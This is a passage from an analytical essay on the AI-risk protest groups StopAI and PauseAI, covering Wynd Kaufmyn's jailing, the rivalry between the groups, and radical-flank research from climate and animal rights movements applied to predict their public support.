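About 20 StopAI members gathered on the steps of City Hall an hour before Kaufmyn was due in court. The speakers included David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that StopAI's press coordinator described as loosely affiliated with the group. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that attended. Kaufmyn said the court had told her the date only the previous Thursday, and she thought many people were watching online. But Gazetteer SF wrote that most of StopAI's events were poorly attended.

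The coverage was very different when Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August. *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026), a profile in The San Francisco Standard, described how she altered an old pair of jeans and planned a birthday dinner on the eve of her surrender. Within days, IBTimes UK (*'Regain Your Humanity'*, 2026), ynet (in Hebrew) and Al Bawaba, a Middle Eastern outlet, had also covered the story. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026) condemned the imprisonment on behalf of a human rights group.

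The facts of the case had barely changed since the press conference, but there was now a simple story about a 69-year-old retired teacher who was said to be the first person in the world jailed for protesting against AI. That is true only if we count people serving a sentence, because Reichstadter had spent at least a night in the same city's jail eight months earlier, awaiting a hearing. Few readers would care about the difference. They would probably remember her age and her willingness to go to jail.

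In an interview from jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn spoke about surveillance, war in Gaza, lost jobs and suicides, as well as AI systems that might take control and kill everyone. The programme then turned to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies and does not block doors. He spoke for far longer, explaining what superintelligence is and asking viewers to contact their lawmakers. Kaufmyn's jailing gave the programme a reason to cover the subject, but Leahy made most of the argument.

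StopAI's theory was therefore partly right. Prosecution brought its cause attention that the blockade alone had not. The original idea was to get that attention by having a jury hear the evidence, but most of the attention came from the punishment. Another week-long jail sentence would no longer be new, so StopAI may need longer sentences or new kinds of protest to attract the same interest.

### Recruits, disruption and concessions

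StopAI remains far from the 12 million protesters it hopes for. In December 2025, KQED described the group as mostly a small number of people who had once lived together in a house in West Oakland. Gazetteer SF found its online presence meagre and its organisers hard to reach. It counted about 20 people at the press conference before the trial and about 20 at the one after the sentencing. Both counts predate the jailing, so they cannot show whether the publicity in August brought in new members.

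Some of StopAI's supporters, like Kaufmyn, met the founders at other protests. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter outside Anthropic, had met him about three months earlier at a demonstration on a different subject. Experienced protesters like these are far fewer than the worried but inactive people the organiser hoped to reach, but they are easier to recruit for a blockade because they already accept the risk of arrest.

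The blockades caused little measurable disruption. The best-documented one closed the front door of an empty building until the police cut a chain. Other protesters went further in August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, when 13 students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours on a Monday (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Even a successful blockade on a working day would do little to slow the training of a model, because training runs in data centres and engineers can supervise it from elsewhere.

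The companies made no visible concession either. OpenAI called the police and did not answer KQED's questions, Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and Amodei did not even agree to a meeting. It would be unfair to expect a company to shut down because people sat in its doorway, but a meeting would have been a small concession.

Research on other campaigns helps explain the result. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or use AI systems. The outcomes depended, among other things, on whether the harm was tangible and traceable to someone, whether the campaigners had allies and public visibility, how much the institution would lose by giving in, and whether anyone could enforce a change. British students, for instance, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had assigned their A-level grades,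 which universities use in admissions. Google's employees stopped the company's work on Project Maven, a military contract.

The students could point to harm to their own grades, and Google needs its employees. StopAI's members could show no comparable harm from systems OpenAI might build in future, and OpenAI does not depend on them. They were also asking for much more, since a permanent ban on AGI would require OpenAI to abandon its main goal. Getting arrested could improve only one of the conditions, StopAI's visibility. The comparison is limited because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases, and many campaigns that achieved nothing probably never became well known enough to study.

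StopAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson about the companies. After the sentencing, Kaufmyn said that its members had begun to demonstrate outside City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over all of San Francisco's supervisors, the members of the city's legislature, starting with their president, Rafael Mandelman, an old acquaintance. The supervisors cannot ban AGI worldwide, but they can agree to meet her. PauseAI also trains its volunteers to approach politicians in person.

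## How do the two groups position themselves against each other?

PauseAI US tells the public that it has nothing to do with StopAI. StopAI seems less concerned with PauseAI and has directed its harshest criticism at the wider AI safety field. Some activists nevertheless work with both groups, and the two groups joined the same march in San Francisco in March 2026.

### How PauseAI keeps its distance

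In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a threat from a man previously associated with StopAI. The article listed StopAI, No AGI and PauseAI together as groups that had demonstrated outside AI companies' offices in the city.

In a statement responding to the news, PauseAI US called StopAI "a completely separate organization" and described its own rules in detail. Organisers check protesters' signs and reject any that someone might read as hinting at violence, such as a picture of blood. One volunteer's job is to make sure nobody blocks the sidewalk. The implied contrast was clear, since StopAI is best known for blocking doors.

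In the statement, PauseAI US also explained the joint protest with Sam Kirchner outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024. Kirchner was still organising under the name No AGI, and PauseAI US said that it had done most of the planning and applied its usual rules. By this account, StopAI did not exist yet, which would make the denial true.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, also objects to StopAI's name. In an online discussion she complained that the founders "did us dirty by basically stealing our name" after she expelled them. They already had another name, No AGI, so they didn't need one that resembled PauseAI's. But "Stop AI" is an obvious name for a group that wants to stop AI, and there is no evidence that they meant to cause confusion.

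At least one critic has confused the two groups, blaming PauseAI for a stunt at a conference. When Elmore asked which stunt, the critic checked with a friend, learned that the protester came from StopAI, and withdrew the complaint. This is only one case, but the critic knew the AI safety field well enough to argue with Elmore about strategy. Someone who has read one newspaper article about the protests is even more likely to mix up the names, and much less likely to know someone who can correct the mistake.

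PauseAI Global has written about radicals in a more detached way. In its 2026 appeal to donors, it included "radical activists that stretch the Overton window" among the groups that AI safety needs. (The Overton window is the range of policies that people consider acceptable at a given time.) PauseAI Global based this on the work of Bill Moyer, an American activist who argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles:

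- Citizens make concern about the problem seem normal.
- Reformers work inside institutions and draft policy.
- Change agents organise the public.
- Rebels use defiance to force the problem onto the public agenda.

PauseAI Global sees itself as a change agent. It conceded that most readers would probably see it as a rebel because it holds protests, but said the protests are meant to show how many people care.

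The appeal did not name StopAI. PauseAI Global welcomed rebels but said it would not ally with anyone it expected to foster violence or use tactics that undermined its long-term aims. It also feared that violent or illegal factions could attach themselves to the movement and destroy its legitimacy. Both PauseAI organisations therefore want to keep their distance from groups that break the law. Elmore describes StopAI's founders as people who wronged her, while PauseAI Global thinks rebels can be useful as long as nobody mistakes PauseAI Global for a rebel group.

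PauseAI Global has a similar problem with Elmore's organisation, which it disowned in 2026 but which still shares most of its name. One of its staff had already admitted that people found the similar names confusing.

### Are the groups "anti-AI"?

PauseAI also rejects the label "anti-AI". When Transformer used it for the protest groups in November 2025, PauseAI members complained in the comments. One wrote that PauseAI was "anti-AGI", that this was completely different, and that the people who called it anti-AI were usually lobbyists for big technology companies. Transformer then clarified that not all of the groups opposed every form of AI. Five months later, the headline of Goldman's Fortune article called PauseAI and StopAI "anti-AI groups".

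In its FAQ, PauseAI says that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists and that many work in AI development. The label matters because someone who likes using a chatbot might accept a halt to training more powerful systems, but would probably not join a campaign against AI in general.

The label fits StopAI better. Its full proposal would ban most of the AI in use today, and its leaders have begun to seek support from people who dislike AI for various reasons. Wynd Kaufmyn told Morgan that StopAI now treats scepticism about AI as a "big-tent issue", including concerns about the resources AI consumes. PauseAI Global has promised to avoid association with general anti-AI feeling because it fears the public will see its members as Luddites.

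PauseAI has drawn on that feeling to some extent, though. In 2026 its chapters ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used worries about work to start conversations about extinction. It also marched through London with Pull the Plug. PauseAI needs recruits from outside the small group who already fear superintelligence, and many of those most willing to protest are angry about AI products that exist now.

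### What StopAI thinks of a pause

StopAI's best-known comment on PauseAI is fairly friendly. WIRED quotes a 2024 press release in which Kirchner said that people in AI and technology might consider PauseAI radical, but the general public did not. He added that the public would not consider a complete stop to AGI development radical either.

This is almost the opposite of a radical flank strategy. A group that wanted to make PauseAI look moderate would emphasise how much further its demands went. Kirchner played down the difference and used PauseAI's acceptability to make StopAI seem acceptable too.

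StopAI sounded less friendly in November 2025, when it ended its statement about Kirchner's expulsion with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." This may have been a dig at PauseAI or may only have meant that StopAI would keep campaigning. One reader thought it was a bad slogan for a day when hundreds of OpenAI employees were worried about their safety.

StopAI believes that no experiment can show that an AGI will stay safe, which leaves little room for ordinary regulation. On this view, a law that makes companies publish their safety tests cannot make AGI safe enough to build. Such a law might still slow the companies down or expose dangerous behaviour, so a supporter of a ban could consistently welcome it as a first step. In practice, StopAI has joined campaigns that ask for much less than a ban, including the march of March 2026. Kaufmyn is also open to different methods, and told Morgan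 that she wanted people from every walk of life to stand up to the billionaires through "civil disobedience, a hunger strike, however".

### StopAI's attacks on the AI safety field

StopAI has been much harsher towards people trying to make advanced AI safe. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The movement also provides much of the funding for AI safety.

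The stunt that Elmore's critic blamed on PauseAI happened in February 2025 at Effective Altruism Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference. According to Transformer, a StopAI protester jumped on stage while Neil Buddy Shah was speaking, called him a murderer and insulted the audience in obscene terms. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. The protester evidently held him responsible for what Anthropic builds.

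Transformer's list of StopAI's clashes with the field includes an April 2025 event with Yoshua Bengio at which a protester began shouting. Bengio was an odd target, since he had signed the 2023 open letter that inspired PauseAI. StopAI has also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky on social media, although he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title resembles StopAI's old slogans.

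StopAI probably attacks people who seem to be on its side because it believes nobody can control AGI. If that is true, safety researchers are working on a problem with no solution, and their work makes the companies look more responsible than they are. Someone who thinks the problem might be solvable would see the same researchers as the best hope of surviving AGI.

StopAI also found an ally in Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism who has called it "sort of a cult". Torres appeared on the first episode of StopAI's podcast, posted a photograph in a StopAI T-shirt, and displayed the stop-sign emoji that its supporters use. In 2025 Torres warned that people in the AI safety community might start talking about using force to prevent AGI, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing for this risk. Later that year a StopAI founder was accused of threatening OpenAI's staff, and Torres denounced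 the alleged threats.

Torres shows that StopAI can appeal to people who distrust effective altruists and would probably not join a group with roots in that movement. Elmore and Joseph Miller, who lead the American and British PauseAI groups, both come from effective altruism.

Elmore has also criticised the field. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising appeal, she accused effective altruists of following AI "like a spectator sport" and of "fanboying for the cool kids". Elsewhere she has said that they dismiss a pause because they want to keep their access to the AI companies. Her complaint resembles StopAI's, but she made it in writing, while StopAI's protester interrupted a talk and swore at the audience.

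### People and events that connect the groups

David Krueger, who works at the University of Montreal, has appeared beside members of both groups. He founded Evitable to organise the public against large-scale risks from AI. At StopAI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, he urged people to take direct, nonviolent action and said that the AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF. StopAI's press coordinator, Valerie Sizemore, considers Evitable loosely affiliated with StopAI, but it is unclear whether Krueger agrees.

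Krueger also spoke at the "Stop the AI Race" march on 21 March 2026, which Michaël Trazzi organised six months after his hunger strike outside DeepMind. The march went to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Two days before it, Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that he expected about 140 people and that the coalition included representatives of PauseAI. He also named Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Sizemore confirmed to Goldman that StopAI took part too.

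StopAI therefore marched in the same coalition as PauseAI, which had publicly denied any connection with it four months earlier, and a close colleague of Yudkowsky, whom StopAI had criticised. The denial could still be true, because Trazzi's coalition ran the march and two groups can join the same protest without planning anything together. But PauseAI's policy of separation did not keep its representatives away from every event that StopAI attended.

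The march's demand made this easier. Trazzi wanted the companies' chief executives to say whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. That demand is much weaker than either group's own, since an executive could meet it with a one-sentence statement and continue as before. Supporters of a pause and supporters of a permanent ban could both make it without settling their disagreement.

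Krueger's *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* (2026) put the turnout at roughly 150. Most of the marchers seemed to him to believe that AI was likely to go rogue and kill everyone, yet most had not attended earlier protests such as PauseAI's. He guessed that they came to this one because of its timing and branding. If he is right about the branding, some people who shared PauseAI's fears were more comfortable marching under a new name. He also thought that almost everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going.

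Trazzi's next march, in July 2026, was meant to bring together 13 groups and about 200 people. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that about half of the participants came from AI safety and the rest from groups such as those opposing data centres. These marches give people an alternative to both PauseAI and StopAI, but they also make it harder for onlookers to tell which group stands for what.

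The groups have few known members in common. StopAI's founders came from PauseAI, and a man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had joined both groups' public online forums, although both groups say he was never a member. Extinction Rebellion links them more distantly. Some of its members mentor StopAI's organisers, and one of its founders, Roger Hallam, helped publicise Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner in the London march.

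Kaufmyn's jailing in August 2026 won her sympathy from outside StopAI. Khan, whose human rights group condemned the sentence, said some supporters called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". Khan treated the case as part of a broad backlash that also included Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause and an appeal by more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers for international coordination to slow frontier AI. Democracy Now! followed Kaufmyn's words from jail with an interview with Connor Leahy. The programme made that connection, so his appearance is not evidence that ControlAI endorsed the blockade.

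PauseAI US has ruled out the kind of cooperation with StopAI that Rosa Parks had with established Black leaders in Montgomery. Parks was secretary of the local branch of the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation. The Montgomery leaders built a bus boycott around her arrest and treated her lawbreaking as part of their own campaign.

### A real quarrel

The evidence suggests that the two groups really quarrelled rather than planned to play different roles. Elmore was still angry with StopAI's founders long after the split. If the groups had planned their roles, they would have had good reason to choose names that people could tell apart, and it would have been strange for Kirchner to claim that neither group was radical.

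Groups can still help each other without meaning to. PauseAI Global's use of Moyer's four roles is the closest either side has come to endorsing a division of labour. The model is an awkward fit because PauseAI Global says people in the four roles should ideally coordinate, but its own rules prevent it from allying with the rebels most likely to break the law.

One commenter on AI safety has made the case for groups that do not coordinate. The commenter thought PauseAI's central demand was mistaken and wanted to belong to the "sensible" side of the movement, but did not want the radicals to disappear. The commenter argued that if every protester is polite, officials can safely refuse to negotiate, because the protesters will stay polite anyway. If a radical group is recruiting from the same pool, each refusal may persuade some disappointed moderates to join it, which gives officials a reason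 to offer the moderates something.

There have been a few such defections, first by StopAI's founders and later by Trazzi, who found a PauseAI protest too mild. But officials will only worry about defections if there are many, and StopAI is still very small.

The commenter cited Gandhi and Martin Luther King as leaders whose peaceful movements benefited from more violent rivals. Another reader objected that King himself had endorsed direct action, including sit-ins and marches that blocked streets. By that comparison, StopAI's blockades resemble King's methods, and PauseAI is more cautious than King was.

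Staying separate benefits PauseAI because politicians could reasonably hold it responsible for StopAI's blockades if it helped to plan them. However, it also means PauseAI cannot offer to call them off. A trade union can end a strike in return for higher pay, but a government that agreed to a pause would have no assurance that StopAI would end its blockades, especially since StopAI wants a permanent ban.

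### Does open hostility help the moderates?

StopAI could make moderates look reasonable by contrast, but it has told people that prominent moderates are part of the problem. Listeners who believe this will trust Bengio or Yudkowsky less, while those who don't may decide that protesters are rude and unreasonable, and become warier of PauseAI too. StopAI's protester at Effective Altruism Global insulted the whole audience, which included the kind of people PauseAI needs as donors and volunteers.

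Open hostility arguably makes the contrast between the two groups clearer. Someone who watched a protester shout at an event with Bengio is unlikely to think that Bengio had sent him. Moderates who praise radicals in private and scold them in public risk being caught, but Elmore can point to an expulsion and years of bad feeling as evidence that the split is real. A politician who wants to meet opponents of the AI race without seeming to reward blockades therefore has good reason to believe that PauseAI US is independent of StopAI.

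This reply works better for Bengio than for PauseAI. The audience could see that Bengio was the target, and so which side he was on. PauseAI was not involved in the interruption at Effective Altruism Global, but Elmore's critic blamed it until a friend explained the difference.

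## What do studies of other movements predict for this pair?

Research on climate and animal rights campaigns suggests that StopAI's blockades will make StopAI less popular and may make PauseAI slightly more popular, if people know both groups and can tell them apart. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on radical flanks in AI activism, so these predictions rest entirely on studies of other movements.

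### Goals and tactics, tested separately

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments on whether a radical group helps a moderate one, and whether any effect comes from the radical group's goals or its tactics.

In the first, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. The description of the first group came in four versions, which varied its goal and its tactics. The group wanted either to improve conditions on farms or to end all eating of animals and use of animal products. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations outside factory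 farms and meat companies' headquarters.

The second experiment repeated the design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. One group, whose description stayed the same throughout, lobbied governments, held peaceful demonstrations, sponsored petitions and ran local training, much as PauseAI does. The other group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year, depending on the version. When its tactics were radical, its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

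| Average rating of the moderate group | When the other group was peaceful | When the other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification with the group (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification with the group (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |
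| Climate: how radical its tactics seemed (100-point scale) | 19.1 | 14.9 |

The moderates got more support beside radicals, although nothing about them had changed. Simpson and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect. A group that sponsors petitions seems less radical beside people who throw stones, so readers feel they have more in common with it and support it more. The data fit this sequence but do not prove it, because people might instead identify with a group after deciding to support it.

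The gain was small in both experiments, about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. It was similar for Republicans, Democrats and independents.

Radical goals, by contrast, did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts what a group does more than what it writes about itself. If so, StopAI's demand for a permanent ban would do little to make a pause look like a compromise, and any benefit to PauseAI would have to come from StopAI's blockades.

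StopAI's tactics and goal are both radical. In both experiments, that combination raised support for the moderates less than radical tactics with a moderate goal did, though the differences could be due to chance. In the climate experiment, radical tactics raised support by about 5 points when the other group's goal was moderate, but by less than 3 when it was radical. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics with a radical goal raised support only from 5.12 to 5.17.

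The design also favoured a contrast because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues accept that a longer gap might lead people to blend their impressions instead. Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments compare the effect of a radical second group with that of a peaceful one. They cannot show how people would have seen PauseAI if StopAI had never existed.

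### What moderates gain by keeping their distance

PauseAI US publicly disowns StopAI, and *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, suggests that this is wise. Participants read about a moderate climate group that either endorsed or distanced itself from the actions of another group, which was either radical or peaceful. When the moderates distanced themselves, support for them was about half a standard deviation higher if the other group was radical than if it was peaceful. When they endorsed the other group, its tactics made almost no difference to support for the moderates.

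Criticising another group made moderates more popular only when that group was radical. Moderates who distanced themselves from a peaceful group were no more popular than those who endorsed one.

PauseAI US's November 2025 statement, which describes checking signs and keeping sidewalks clear, closely resembles the distancing in this experiment. PauseAI Global's view that a movement needs some "rebels" is more ambivalent, but probably few people other than its donors have read it.

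The size of the gain also seems to depend on the audience. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment in Britain and one in the United States. In the British experiment, 485 people read about a campaign against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food. Support for the peaceful campaigners averaged 3.36 out of 7 when a second group was also peaceful, and 4.12 when the second group harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard.

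The American story closely resembles the split between PauseAI and StopAI. It described a movement against fracking that had divided over tactics into two groups, Green Uintah and Stop Fracking. Across all 455 participants, the peaceful group's gain in support when the other group was violent was too small to distinguish from chance. Strong sympathisers with the environmental cause did support the peaceful group more, by about half a point out of 7, but people who cared little for the cause did not. This may explain the larger effect in Britain, where nearly all the participants were sympathetic.

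In the American experiment, support for the violent radical group averaged 2.70 when the other group was also violent, but 1.91 when the other group was peaceful. If the same holds for AI, PauseAI's good behaviour makes StopAI look worse.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Just Stop Oil was a small British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. In November 2022 its members climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for a week. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey the same people before and after the protests. It published the results in *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*.

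Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second. Over those two weeks, the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable towards Friends of the Earth.

The survey had no control group because the researchers could not keep part of the British public from seeing the news. The COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight, and people who followed it may have heard more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to environmental charities, without one causing the other. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit were responsible, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies. They did not, and if anything the link was slightly negative. This makes the summit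 a less likely explanation for the link with Friends of the Earth, but it does not rule out other explanations.

The reported increase in support for Friends of the Earth probably overstates the effect of the blockade. In Social Change Lab's analysis, a one-point rise in awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points. By a rough calculation, that would explain about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point increase in average support, or about a third.

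The measure of awareness was also unreliable. About 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but around 60% also claimed to have heard of organisations the researchers had invented. Some people may like to appear well informed about environmental groups and to approve of them. The questionnaire also described Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth together, which could have sharpened the contrast between them.

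Respondents who became more aware of Just Stop Oil had more favourable opinions of Friends of the Earth, but they were no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for it. A later article in Big Issue is more encouraging, reporting that people exposed to Just Stop Oil's actions were more likely to volunteer, donate to charity or contact their MP. But that describes climate action in general, and PauseAI needs people to volunteer for its own campaign.

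### Why radicals can lose support while moderates gain it

Six earlier experiments appear to contradict all this. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that people supported movements less when protesters used extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion.

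Feinberg and Willer also worked on the 2022 experiments with Simpson. The two sets of results are compatible because the earlier experiments measured support for the protesters' own movement, while the later ones measured support for a separate, peaceful group. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics increased support for the peaceful group but reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 out of 7. Radical goals reduced the radical group's support more, from 4.46 to 2.53. StopAI may therefore lose more supporters through its demand for a permanent ban than through its blockades.

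Polls during an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign show a similar split between support for a group and support for its cause. Support for the organisation fell over three surveys until only 18.1% of respondents backed its protests, but support for its climate policies held steady, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes two studies in which Australian psychologists found that disruption turned people against the activists, but found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found that Germans disliked obstructive protests, though these had no significant effect on support for climate goals.

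A French experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, is harder to reconcile with the others. Researchers showed each person in a representative sample of 8,001 one of several protests, including a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and support fell further as the protests became more extreme. They did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

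This experiment had almost five times as many participants as the larger of Simpson's two, so its result deserves considerable weight. If the French moderates did not distance themselves from the radicals, the absence of a gain would agree with the Austrian result. But Simpson's moderates gained without distancing themselves. The contrast effect may be real but occur only with some descriptions and audiences.

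### The value of attention

Experiments also leave out the main purpose of disruptive protest, getting noticed. In his critique *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden points out that researchers make sure every participant hears about the protest. Outside the laboratory, a blockade may reach far more people than a march, so it could do more good overall even if it persuades a smaller share of the people it reaches.

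Attention multiplies the effect of a protest, whether that effect is good or bad. Suppose 10,000 people hear about a march and it wins over 2% of them, or 200 people. A blockade that a million people hear about would win over 1,000 if it persuaded just 0.1%. But if the people it put off outnumbered those it persuaded by 0.1% of that million, the cause would lose 1,000 supporters overall.

In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt tested the effects of 100 real British news articles about disruptive protests. The preliminary results compare 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as one of the country's main problems. Support for environmental policies was 3% higher, from a baseline of 47%, but the share who considered themselves environmentalists was 5% lower,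 from a baseline of 54%. Perhaps some readers agreed with the protesters' policies but wanted to distance themselves from the protesters.

Insulate Britain is an encouraging precedent for a group as small as StopAI. According to Resilience, a few activists got their demands into national newspapers by blocking the M25. They wanted the government to insulate all social housing by 2025 and all homes by 2030. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) credit the group with drawing more attention to home insulation.

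Just Stop Oil had more trouble getting its message across. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Newspapers usually covered its protests as disorder or crime, and only about 14% of the articles that named the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. As the campaign went on, reporters quoted activists less often and quoted annoyed members of the public more often.

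StopAI's name may create the same problem. Someone who hears only the name could reasonably conclude that the group wants to stop all AI. That misunderstanding could make PauseAI seem more reasonable or make both groups sound like opponents of technology.

### Predictions for StopAI and PauseAI

Applied to the AI groups, these findings suggest the following:

1. StopAI will be less popular than PauseAI, and will lose support if its tactics become more extreme.
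2. People who know both groups will support PauseAI slightly more than they would if StopAI protested peacefully. The gain will probably be a few points on a 100-point scale.
3. Most of that gain will come from people who already worry about AI.
4. StopAI's blockades and arrests will help PauseAI more than its demand for a permanent ban will.
5. PauseAI will benefit more from criticising StopAI than from defending it.
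6. StopAI's protests will have little effect on public support for a pause, and could move it in either direction.
7. More people will hear about StopAI's arrests than will be able to say what it wants.

The safest prediction is that StopAI will be unpopular, because nearly every study supports it. The French experiment gives good reason to doubt that PauseAI will gain anything. The effect on support for a pause is also uncertain, since support for climate policies fell among the French participants and rose among the British readers.

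### Do people know both groups and can they tell them apart?

The contrast between a radical group and a moderate one can only influence people who have heard of both. Just Stop Oil was one of Britain's best-known protest groups, and the Daily Mail alone mentioned it more than 2,500 times in three years. StopAI usually gathers about 20 people and has received wide coverage only a few times, mainly when its investigator served Sam Altman with a subpoena and when Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail.

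Suppose that 5% of adults know both AI groups, and that StopAI's tactics raise their support for PauseAI by 4 points out of 100, as in the climate experiment. Average support among all adults would then rise by 0.2 points, a change that an ordinary national poll would miss. If opinions varied as much as they did in that experiment, pollsters would have to question roughly 300,000 people before the protests and another 300,000 afterwards to have a good chance of detecting it.

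The effect could still matter among a few unusually influential people. AI safety donors, technology reporters and some legislators' staff are much more likely than the public to know both groups. Many of the donors also share PauseAI's fears, and sympathisers reacted most strongly in the American fracking experiment. But most of these studies surveyed the public, whose reactions may be a poor guide to a professional grantmaker's. Haines's research on civil rights funding is closer to PauseAI's situation because it examined what donors gave.

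The public may find it hard to tell PauseAI and StopAI apart. Participants in the experiments read a clear description of each group and answered questions to check that they had understood it, and Dasch and colleagues excluded anyone who failed. The results therefore describe people who know which group did what, while an ordinary reader may see "Stop AI" in one headline and "PauseAI" in another several months later. The names are so similar that even a critic who knew the field mixed them up.

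Opponents may also encourage the confusion. When Britain's Labour Party proposed to end new oil and gas licences, the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Public opinion turned against the proposed ban in the summer of 2023, mostly among Conservative voters, and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the government's arguments about energy security rather than to the protests. An AI company's lobbyists could still use StopAI to attack PauseAI in the same way.

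News coverage is also less neutral than the descriptions in most of these experiments. Testori (2026) points out in *Do Words Matter* that earlier flank research rarely used the hostile language found in newspapers and on social media.

### Are StopAI's sit-ins radical enough?

In both of Simpson's experiments, members of the radical group threw stones at cars or advocated violence against farmers, which is far more extreme than anything StopAI does at its blockades. The animal rights activists also kept people out of offices, as StopAI tries to do, but participants read about that together with the blood and entrails, so its separate effect is unknown.

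Americans may not find a sit-in very shocking. In research at George Mason University, people considered marches and sit-ins more acceptable than road blockades or damage to artworks, according to Poland Insight's *Radical Climate Protest Tactics May Reduce Public Support for Climate Action*. A protest as mild as StopAI's blockade of an empty office might do PauseAI little harm, but it would also do little to make PauseAI look moderate by comparison.

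What counts as radical also depends on where it happens. A climate activist from Singapore, commenting on Social Change Lab's results, said the police there must approve even a solo protest, so one person standing in the street for 15 minutes can seem extreme. People in San Francisco are used to much larger and more disruptive demonstrations.

Violence would create a much stronger contrast, but only if people blamed the right group. In the climate experiment, the stone-throwers belonged to a named organisation, and the peaceful group beside it gained support. When someone with disputed links to both AI groups commits a crime, readers aren't told so clearly which group is responsible, so they may blame StopAI alone, both groups or neither. Dasch and colleagues also cite a study of anti-austerity protests in Barcelona, where an unexpected riot reduced support for the movement.

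### Where the comparison with climate protest is weak

People already knew a lot about climate change when Just Stop Oil began. In a British survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned, 82% of respondents agreed that it was an important issue. Someone who holds that opinion has little reason to abandon it because a protester has blocked the road. Many people have thought much less about superintelligence, and they could first hear that AI might cause human extinction from a report about StopAI. What they think of the protesters may then affect how seriously they take the danger.

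StopAI's protests could help or harm PauseAI. Judging by the 2023 poll that encouraged StopAI's organiser, the public may be receptive to the protesters. But if the first person to explain the danger seems unreasonable, listeners may dismiss the danger before hearing PauseAI's more careful explanation.

PauseAI is also much less familiar than Friends of the Earth, which half of the British respondents supported before the motorway blockade. A well-known charity can benefit from comparison with a radical group because people already have some idea of what the charity does. PauseAI must first explain who it is, and many people will find its demand radical even beside StopAI's.

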